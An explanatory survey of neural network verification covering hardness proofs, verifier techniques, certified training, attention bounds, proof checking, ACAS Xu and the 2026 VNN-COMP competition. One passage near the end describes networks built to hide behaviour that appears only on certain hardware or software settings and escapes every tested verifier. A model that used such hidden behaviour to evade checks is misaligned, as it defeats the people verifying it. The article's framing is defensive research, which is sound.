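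Each unit's output is either zero or positive, so 50 units have more than a quadrillion combinations of states. With few inputs, most of these combinations never occur. If the 50 units form one hidden layer and the network has two inputs, a straight line separates the inputs where each unit is zero from those where it is positive. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions. With ten inputs, the same 50 units can produce up to about 13 billion regions. The network is linear within each region, so a verifier can use linear programming to find the lowest score in each region in turn.

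*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for networks with several hidden layers. Each new layer can divide every existing region. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each, the running time is about n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network. This is polynomial when the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, but it is far too slow for image networks, which have thousands of inputs.

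### Writing a logical formula as a network

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026) gives a particularly clear version of the argument in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turning any 3-SAT formula into a network with one hidden layer and four units per clause.

The network has one input per variable, which may take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "a or b or not c", the three parts have the values a, b and 1 − c. Three of the units each take one of these values, v, and compute max(0, v − 1/2). The network multiplies their outputs by 2/3 and adds them up, so each fully true part contributes 1/3. The fourth unit corrects for clauses with more than one true part. It computes max(0, m − 1/3), where m is the average of the three values, and the network subtracts the result.

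| True parts in the clause | From the first three units | Subtracted by the fourth unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output if it holds and nothing if it doesn't. The inputs may also take values in between, so Soltanalian has to rule out that some half-true input gives a higher output than any proper choice of true and false. Setting every input to 1/2, for example, gives −1/6 per clause. He proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 rounded up, never lowers the output. For a formula with m clauses, it follows that

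highest output = (m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied.

The specification that the output always stays below m/3 is true exactly when the formula has no solution, and rounding a counterexample gives a solution. A verifier that always gave the right answer in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. The construction closely resembles the one for tree ensembles, with four units in place of each small tree.

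*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whatever the input region, as long as it has some volume. The later paper by Froese, Grillo and others proves that even approximating a network's highest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

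### Does random noise in the weights help?

One might hope that Soltanalian's network is hard to verify because its weights balance exactly. Real weights are unlikely to do so, since training involves random choices. Linear programming offers some encouragement. The simplex method can take exponential time on contrived problems, but in the early 2000s Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes its expected running time polynomial.

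Soltanalian shows that noise doesn't remove the hardness of exact verification in the same way. He relies on a stronger result about 3-SAT, due to Johan Håstad. Even if every formula either has a solution or has no assignment that satisfies more than 90% of its clauses, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. With 1,000 clauses, the network's highest output is 333.3 for the first kind and at most 300 for the second. If the specification sets the limit halfway between, at 316.7, there is a margin of about 16.7 on either side.

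He then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. By his bounds, the noise moves the output by less than 9 on average, even at the input where it has the most effect. The margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin stays larger. With m clauses, the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), so a verifier that was fast on the noisy network would still solve the original problem. Therefore, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe.

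The theorem covers one small amount of noise, and it lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added. Soltanalian rules out a general guarantee that small irregularities in the weights make exact verification fast, but he doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Exact verification is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case, but the best one could still be much faster than trying every combination of unit states. To get sharper limits on the running time, researchers usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps.

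Froese and colleagues used this hypothesis in their 2026 paper to argue that going through all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. They converted the search for a clique of k nodes in a graph into the verification of a network with k inputs. If the hypothesis were true, finding the clique would take a number of steps equal to the size of the graph raised to a power that grows in proportion to k. The exponent of the running time for verifying a network with a fixed number of layers would then have to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella also assumed the hypothesis for one of the limits in their 2024 paper, but that limit concerned whether a layer ever gives two inputs the same output.

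In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms found by their AI models. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

time. As n grows, the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts the hypothesis. It nevertheless ends up larger than n^0.99, so the improvement is slight. It is also far out of practical reach. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Nobody will verify a network faster because of them. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo himself expected no immediate consequences for almost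 anyone outside his field.

Verification is still NP-hard. The proof converts formulas into networks and does not depend on the hypothesis, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far from polynomial.

A second result of Froese and colleagues also survives, because it rests on a weaker assumption: when searching for a clique of size k, the effect of k on the running time can't be confined to a factor separate from the size of the graph. An algorithm that took 2^d × N² steps for a network of size N with d inputs would contradict this assumption. For ten inputs and N = 1,000, it would need about a billion steps, while N^d is 10^30. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption, but the new algorithms don't refute it. So, as far as anyone knows, the exponent of N must still depend on the number of inputs.

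The limit on how fast the exponent grows has lost its support. An algorithm that took N^(√d) steps would be much faster than one that took N^d, since with 100 inputs the exponent would be 10 instead of 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out such an algorithm, but the weaker assumption doesn't. Molter describes a possible replacement, proposed by Stefan Szeider, which directly assumes that a certain clique problem on a square grid has no substantially faster algorithm. This would restore the old limit for finding cliques, and the conversion by Froese and colleagues would then extend it to networks. However, researchers have had only weeks to look for a counterexample.

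Limits based on the number of units become only slightly weaker. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is compatible with the new algorithms. They show that it rules out algorithms that solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^a) steps for any a below 1, such as 0.99. The same limit applies to any problem into which a 3-SAT formula can be converted without growing by more than a constant factor, and Soltanalian's conversion needs only four units per clause. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, exact verification of a network with N units therefore can't always be done in fewer than 2^(N^0.99) steps, compared with 2^(cN) under the refuted hypothesis.

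### The model families compared

The costs below are for the worst case. For tree ensembles and networks, the NP-complete problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists.

| Model family | Cost of exact verification | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One pass over the weights | Nothing needed |
| Single decision tree | One pass over the tree | Nothing needed |
| Nearest neighbour, one neighbour | One linear program per stored example with another label | Fewer stored examples |
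| Nearest neighbour, k neighbours | Up to one linear program per set of k examples | A small k |
| Support vector machine with a kernel | NP-hard for a quadratic kernel | No kernel, which makes it linear |
| Large-spread tree ensemble | Polynomial | Nothing needed |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | Few trees or few inputs |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Few inputs and few layers |

Exact verification of tree ensembles and ReLU networks falls in the same worst-case complexity class. Replacing a network with several hundred boosted trees may make verification easier in practice, but there is no general guarantee that it will. A fast exact answer is guaranteed only for more restricted models, such as a single tree or a large-spread ensemble.

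Tree ensembles have one theoretical advantage over deep networks when there are few inputs. An ensemble with a single input changes its output only at its thresholds, so a verifier can check every interval between them. A deep network's output can have far more straight pieces than the network has units. Two ReLU units can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises to 1 and returns to 0, and each further layer of two units can fold the result again, doubling the number of pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, and twenty layers produce more than a million. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers can grow.

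## How do neural network verifiers work?

Neural network verifiers calculate bounds on what a network can output, then search for an exact answer only where the bounds are too loose. The search can still take exponential time, but good bounds often leave little to search. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) lists three techniques that verifiers combine: passing a whole set of inputs through the network, giving the problem to an optimisation program, and splitting it into smaller problems.

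Another version of the toy brake is small enough to show all three:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) − 0.05.

As before, the gap x1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, the closing speed x2 is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the brake is safe if y stays positive. At the centre of this square of inputs, (0.6, 0.3), y is 0.25.

### Interval bounds

The inputs to the two units are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 0.9. The smallest possible z1 is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Unit 1 is therefore always active, meaning that its input is positive and it outputs z1 unchanged.

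The smallest possible z2 is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the largest is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.2. Unit 2 is undecided, because it is active for some inputs and outputs zero for others. Its output is between 0 and 0.2. Combining the worst values gives

y ≥ 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.15.

This bound is too loose to prove anything. Unit 1 has its lowest output at (0.5, 0.4) and unit 2 has its highest at (0.7, 0.4), so no single input produces both.

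Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation through every layer. It is sound and takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it is incomplete because intervals don't record that different units depend on the same inputs. For example, intervals alone give x1 − x1 a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always 0. These errors usually grow from layer to layer.

### Linear bounds

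A tighter method bounds each undecided unit with straight lines. Between z2 = −0.2 and z2 = 0.2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line joining its end points, 0.5z2 + 0.1. Because y subtracts the output of unit 2, an upper line for that unit gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x1 − x2) − [0.5(x1 + x2 − 0.9) + 0.1] − 0.05 = 0.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.3.

The right-hand side is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.4), where it is 0.25 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.05. This is closer but still inconclusive. No other upper line would do better, because any line above ReLU at both ends of the range must be at least 0.1 at z2 = 0, the value of z2 at that corner.

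CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with an upper or lower line until only the inputs remain. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1.

The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. Suppose a network computes ReLU(z) − 0.5z, with z between −0.2 and 0.2. Its true minimum is 0. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.1, while α = 0.5 gives 0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the final bound.

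Linear bounds are sound but incomplete. They take longer to compute than interval bounds because they require l and u for every hidden unit, and good values require a separate backward calculation for each unit. Graphics processors can do many of these calculations at once.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Both methods are examples of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s and that Astrée is based on. Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a larger set that has a simpler shape, as Urban and Miné explain.

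One such shape, the zonotope, describes each number as a centre plus fixed multiples of shared variables, which each range from −1 to 1. For the toy brake, x1 = 0.6 + 0.1s and x2 = 0.3 + 0.1t, so z2 = 0.1s + 0.1t. Because s and t also appear in z1, the verifier tracks how the two units vary together.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes how zonotopes pass through a network. Weighted sums and decided units cause no loss of precision. For an undecided unit, the verifier has to enlarge the shape, typically by adding a new variable. Unit 2's output becomes 0.05 + 0.05s + 0.05t + 0.05r, where r is new, and the result is

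y = 0.2 + 0.05s − 0.15t − 0.05r.

Its lowest value is again −0.05. Zonotopes are sound but incomplete. The number of variables grows with each undecided unit, so tools try to limit it, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes.

Star sets, which Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, also allow linear constraints on the shared variables. An exact analysis can then split the set along s + t = 0, where unit 2 switches on, and compute the output on each part without error. On one side y = 0.25 + 0.1s − 0.1t, and on the other y = 0.25 − 0.2t. The minimum is 0.05 on both sides, so the brake is safe.

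This exact version is sound and complete, but the number of sets can double at every undecided unit. A faster, incomplete version keeps a single set and uses straight-line bounds. The verifier PyRAT uses a similar shape, the constrained zonotope. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes how the zonotope's constraints help when PyRAT splits a problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

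Branch and bound starts with a fast bound and splits the problem this way only if that bound is inconclusive. It then bounds each part. For the toy brake, it can split on unit 2.

If unit 2 is inactive, it outputs zero, and

y = x1 − x2 − 0.05 ≥ 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.05.

If unit 2 is active, it outputs z2, and

y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 0.9) − 0.05 = 0.85 − 2x2 ≥ 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.05.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so this is a proof. At (0.5, 0.4), y is exactly 0.05, so no better bound exists.

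For a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases. It removes a case when the bound proves it safe, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the case on another unit. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, gives an example with four hidden units, which have 16 combinations of active and inactive states. The verifier needs only four final cases, one of which covers eight combinations.

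*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes another common strategy, splitting the inputs instead of the units. This suits networks with few inputs, though it isn't always quicker. For example, a verifier using the linear bounds above needs four pieces if it halves the toy square along x2, then x1, then x2 again wherever the bound is inconclusive, compared with two cases when it splits the units.

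Branch and bound on the units is sound and complete if the verifier solves each fully split case exactly. It is slow when many units are undecided and the bounds stay loose after many splits. Tighter bounds can rule out many cases at once, but they take longer to compute for each case.

### Integer programming and constraint solving

An engineer can also write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, as Kantchelian and colleagues did for tree ensembles. For unit 2, let h be the output and let a be 0 if the unit is inactive and 1 if it is active. The constraints are

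h ≥ 0, h ≥ z2, h ≤ 0.2a, h ≤ z2 + 0.2(1 − a).

With a = 0, they force h to be 0 and z2 to be at most 0. With a = 1, they force h to equal z2. A solver then looks for the lowest y. It usually starts by letting a take fractional values, which makes the problem easier. The highest possible h is then 0.5z2 + 0.1, the same line as before, and the lowest y is −0.05. The solver next tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and finds that the lowest y is 0.05 in both cases.

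Constraint solvers check whether any input gives y ≤ 0. Urban and Miné credit Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks, which used this approach. Pulina and Tacchella tested it on a network with three hidden units, where making the approximation ten times as precise made the problem a hundred times as large.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, handles ReLU directly. It extends the simplex method for linear programming and keeps a trial value for every variable. For the toy brake, the trial values might be x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.4 and h = 0.1, which give y = −0.05. But z2 is then 0, so h should also be 0. Correcting h raises y to 0.05, which violates the condition that y ≤ 0.

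Reluplex keeps repairing such violations, and if it has to repair the same unit too often, it splits the problem into two cases for that unit. Both cases are impossible here, so no counterexample exists. Marabou, its successor, added tighter bounds and can work on parts of the input space in parallel.

The table compares the methods on the toy brake. All of them are sound if the computer's arithmetic is exact.

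| Method | Result | Complete? | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | y ≥ −0.15 | No | Very little |
| Linear bounds | y ≥ −0.05 | No | Backward calculations for many hidden units |
| Zonotopes | y ≥ −0.05 | No | A new variable for each undecided unit |
| Exact star sets | y ≥ 0.05 | Yes | The number of sets can double at each undecided unit |
| Branch and bound on units | y ≥ 0.05 | Yes | The number of cases can double with each level of splitting |
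| Mixed-integer programming | y ≥ 0.05 | Yes | A whole-number variable for each undecided unit |
| Reluplex | No input gives y ≤ 0 | Yes | Repeated repairs and splits |

Current tools combine several of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses linear bounds with adjustable slopes inside branch and bound. It also adds cutting planes (extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of values) and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

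### Training a network for tight bounds

Instead of improving the verifier, engineers can train the network so that simple bounds are enough, which is called certified training. In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues did this with intervals. At each training step, the computer bounds the network's scores over a box around each training example and finds the worst scores that those bounds allow. Training then minimises

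(1 − κ) × ordinary error + κ × error at the worst scores,

where κ gradually increases.

Suppose training changes the 0.9 in the toy brake to 1.1. Then z2 is between −0.4 and 0, so unit 2 outputs zero throughout the square. The interval bound becomes 0.1 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.05, which is exact. But the network is now linear throughout the square and has lost a bend that might have helped it fit the data. The original brake was also safe, and training penalised it only because the interval bound was loose.

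Certified training therefore reduces accuracy partly because it rules out networks that are robust but hard to bound. Robustness itself can also reduce accuracy when inputs with different labels lie close together. In 2021, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues found that training with tighter bounds often gave worse results than training with intervals, because the tighter bounds made the training problem harder to optimise. A more recent compromise from Alessandro De Palma and colleagues combines the interval penalty with the error on an actual attack.

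A verifier can also bound how steep the network is. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When the change in input means the largest shift in either coordinate, the toy brake's constant is 2. Each input may shift by up to 0.1, so y ≥ 0.25 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is a proof. But the exact constant of a large network is hard to find, so verifiers usually multiply together a bound for each layer. Here that gives a constant of 4 and y ≥ 0.25 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.15, which is too low to be a proof. Some engineers therefore build networks from layers with small constants, which keeps the product small but restricts what the network can learn.

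### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without information about a model's internals. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known form in 2019. The method takes any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often on these noisy copies of the input.

If the most common label has probability at least p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g's answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line length below

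R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With two labels, the formula becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula holds even for the worst possible arrangement of labels. Among all classifiers with the same p_A, a shift in the input reduces the top class's share of the noisy vote most when f has a straight boundary and the input moves directly towards it. In that case, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input, and the vote is evenly split when the input reaches it.

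For the toy brake with σ = 0.1, about 88% of noisy copies of (0.6, 0.3) give "do not brake", so the radius is about 0.118. This doesn't reach the corners of the square, which are 0.141 away. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the box are 28 times as far from the centre as the largest change to any one pixel, so smoothing is poorly suited to proving this kind of robustness.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Engineers instead run f on many noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit for p_A. With 10,000 copies, the limit here would be about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius to about 0.113. Each time it runs, the method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. More copies make the estimate more precise but don't make the guarantee certain.

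The guarantee also applies only to g. If an engineer certifies g but installs f, the installed model may still give a wrong answer near the input. Each decision by g requires many runs of f, and the noise usually reduces accuracy. However, smoothing works on large networks and tree ensembles without modification.

### Why attention is harder to bound

A ReLU unit bends one number at a time. An attention layer gets its relevance scores by multiplying numbers that can all change together. For each token, such as a word or a patch of an image, it computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. The score s_j that one token gives to token j is the product of its query with j's key, scaled by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights,

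a_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)),

and the layer outputs the average of the values using those weights.

Even one product is hard to bound tightly. Suppose a number q from the query and a number k from the key are each between −1 and 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that linear upper bounds on a product usually come from one of two planes. For these ranges, the planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = k = 0, both equal 1, but the product is 0. An attention score in GPT-2 sums 64 such products before scaling.

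Taking the lower of the two planes at each point gives a tighter bound, but the result isn't flat, and carrying every combination of planes through the network would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues rewrite the lower of A and B as A − ReLU(A − B), which existing methods for ReLU can bound. In 1,400 tests on sentiment classifiers, this gave tighter bounds for most tasks but took longer.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead attribute the difficulty to softmax. Their method finds the exact worst case when the verifier has only a separate range for each score. In the worst case, every score is at one end of its range. After sorting the tokens by how much they contribute to the output, the verifier only has to check combinations that give the tokens with the lowest contributions their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. With 49 tokens, this leaves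 50 combinations instead of 2^49, or about 563 trillion.

The tests used small attention networks with 16 tokens and let each pixel's value change by up to 0.03. For networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20% to 78%. For all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) argues that the main difficulty in verifying attention is multiplying the query by the keys. It proves that if the query is fixed and each token varies within a box or an ellipsoid, a computer can find the exact worst case for one attention head in polynomial time. If the query can also vary within a box, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens.

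These results are compatible. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no method can get a tighter softmax bound from each score's range alone, so a better bound has to use other information. For example, if two scores each range from −1 to 1 but are always equal, their weights are always 50% each, but the separate ranges allow a split of 88% to 12%. Ataei seems right about where the remaining difficulty lies, though the jump from 20% to 78% shows that loose softmax bounds also mattered a lot.

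Ataei also proves that bounding one operation at a time adds up worst cases that may not occur together, much as intervals do for the toy brake. In tests on individual attention heads in GPT-2, his joint method typically gave bounds four to twenty times as tight as those from CROWN and α-CROWN, though these tests don't prove anything about the whole model.

Lipschitz methods have a more basic problem with attention, because its steepness has no upper limit over all possible inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, describes replacements for the query–key product that avoid this, but reports that no transformer has been certified against changes as large as convolutional networks have been.

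### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can use a sound method and still give a wrong answer because of a bug. If it wrongly declares a network safe, the error is hard to notice because there may be no known counterexample. To expose such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples that standard attacks couldn't find, so any verifier that declared one of these cases safe had to be wrong.

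Their tests exposed errors in three established verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a software library that mishandled average pooling, in which the network averages small windows of numbers. The library assumed that successive windows never overlap or leave gaps, and when they did, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly declared 90% of the cases safe for one small vision transformer and all of them for another, probably because of a problem with an external solver.

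In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers still gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample.

Rounding can also cause wrong answers, because most verifiers use floating-point numbers for speed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers described as exact. A verifier can reduce this risk by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

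### Proofs that another program can check

A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To support a claim of safety, the verifier can produce a proof that a simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a method based on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction.

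For the toy brake, suppose y ≤ 0. If unit 2 is inactive, adding x1 ≥ 0.5 and −x2 ≥ −0.4 gives x1 − x2 ≥ 0.1, so y ≥ 0.05, which is a contradiction. If unit 2 is active, doubling −x2 ≥ −0.4 gives −2x2 ≥ −0.8, and again y ≥ 0.05. The proof consists of the case split, the multipliers (1 and 1 if unit 2 is inactive, 0 and 2 if it is active) and a short proof that unit 1 is always active. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases cover every input. If a rounding error in the verifier produces a wrong multiplier, the check fails.

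The same work explains that such proofs can be enormous because a network may need exponentially many cases. If every safe network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Verifiers also record many intermediate facts that the final proof doesn't use. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which facts each step depends on and delete the rest. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, to produce proofs, a verifier may also have to switch off optimisations that its proof format doesn't support.

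The checker has to be trustworthy too. The method in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* records only the splits, and the checker solves the linear program for each final case. This keeps proofs compact. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but it relies on a commercial solver being correct.

*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, removes that dependence. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in the theorem prover Imandra that it never accepts a false proof of safety. The checker took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also proposes proofs written in exact fractions, so nobody has to trust the solver that produced them.

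### The network that actually runs

As the rounding in SoftSign shows, a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the installed network. The order of operations can also change the result. For example, the exact value of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1, but a computer using 32-bit numbers gets 0, because it can't store 2^24 + 1 exactly (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). If it subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

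Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on certain hardware or with certain software settings. Every verifier they tested missed it. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but a malicious supplier could build one.

For ordinary networks, a proof with some margin gives reasonable protection against rounding errors. The toy brake's margin of 0.05 is far larger than its rounding errors of around 0.0000001. But errors can build up in a large network, so an engineer needs a bound on the total error before relying on the margin.

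Researchers are also trying to include the computer's arithmetic in the proof. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, with explicit rules for floating-point numbers, and checks verification results against those definitions. It doesn't verify all the outside software that may run the network. Manino and colleagues conclude that to check the C code that implements a network, software verifiers first need built-in support for mathematical functions and methods designed for neural network code.

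## How large and how useful are the networks that have been verified?

Researchers have proved useful rules about small networks that take a few physical quantities as input, and narrower claims about an image network with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). For language models, the proofs cover very small changes to short inputs. Faster verifiers would extend these results, but for many tasks the harder problem is that nobody can write down the rule to be proved.

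### Aircraft collision avoidance

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how good each instruction would be in a very large number of situations, and stored the scores in a lookup table. The five instructions are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for aircraft hardware, so in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it.

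Engineers usually split the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the table. However, the networks are harder to check than the table, which a computer can check simply by going through its entries.

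Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017 and tested it on ten properties of these networks. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one. Another is that the network advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left. As with the toy brake, the inputs are physical quantities, so people could write rules about the task itself.

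The first rule is narrower than it sounds, because its formal version covers only aircraft that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Those aircraft are less than a second from passing each other, so a proof of the rule does not cover what the network advised earlier.

In 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 verification competition included 186 combinations of network and property and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45. Computers have also improved, so better algorithms explain only part of the speedup.

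The 47 counterexamples mean that the network broke the rule in a quarter of the cases. The competition also added 50 monotonicity checks, which test whether an output of these networks moves in the expected direction as an input changes. Four tools found a counterexample in every check. A network can evidently approximate a table well on average and still break simple rules.

### The 2026 competition

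The verification competition VNN-COMP gives every tool the same instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams entered and there were 16 regular benchmarks, or sets of related instances, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances.

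The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It mostly combines known methods, but its developers think its fast branch-and-bound solver may be new.

The organisers also counted wrong results, including missing counterexamples.

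| Tool | Wrong results | Overall place |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 4 |
| nnenum | 58 | 11 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 9 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 12 |
| CORA | 1 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v | 0 | 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 |

Agate's developer attributes its errors to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Such errors are less dangerous than false proofs of safety. SobolBox relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound. A single benchmark of sentence classifiers accounted for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58.

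The organisers can normally catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a zero in the table doesn't establish that a tool is sound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark of vision transformers (transformers that classify images), while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT made mistakes on two other benchmarks, so there is some reason to doubt its 200 proofs. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof.

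### Who chooses the problems

People who propose a benchmark choose the networks, the properties and the time limits, and many also filter the instances, so the 94% figure does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of neural networks.

Some ways of building benchmarks make the competition harder. For two benchmarks of image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. For the vision transformers, it also removed images whose classification a strong attack could change. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

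Other choices make verification easier. People who propose networks for the competition have little reason to submit one that no tool can load, so they often shrink or simplify it first. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and they replace layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify.

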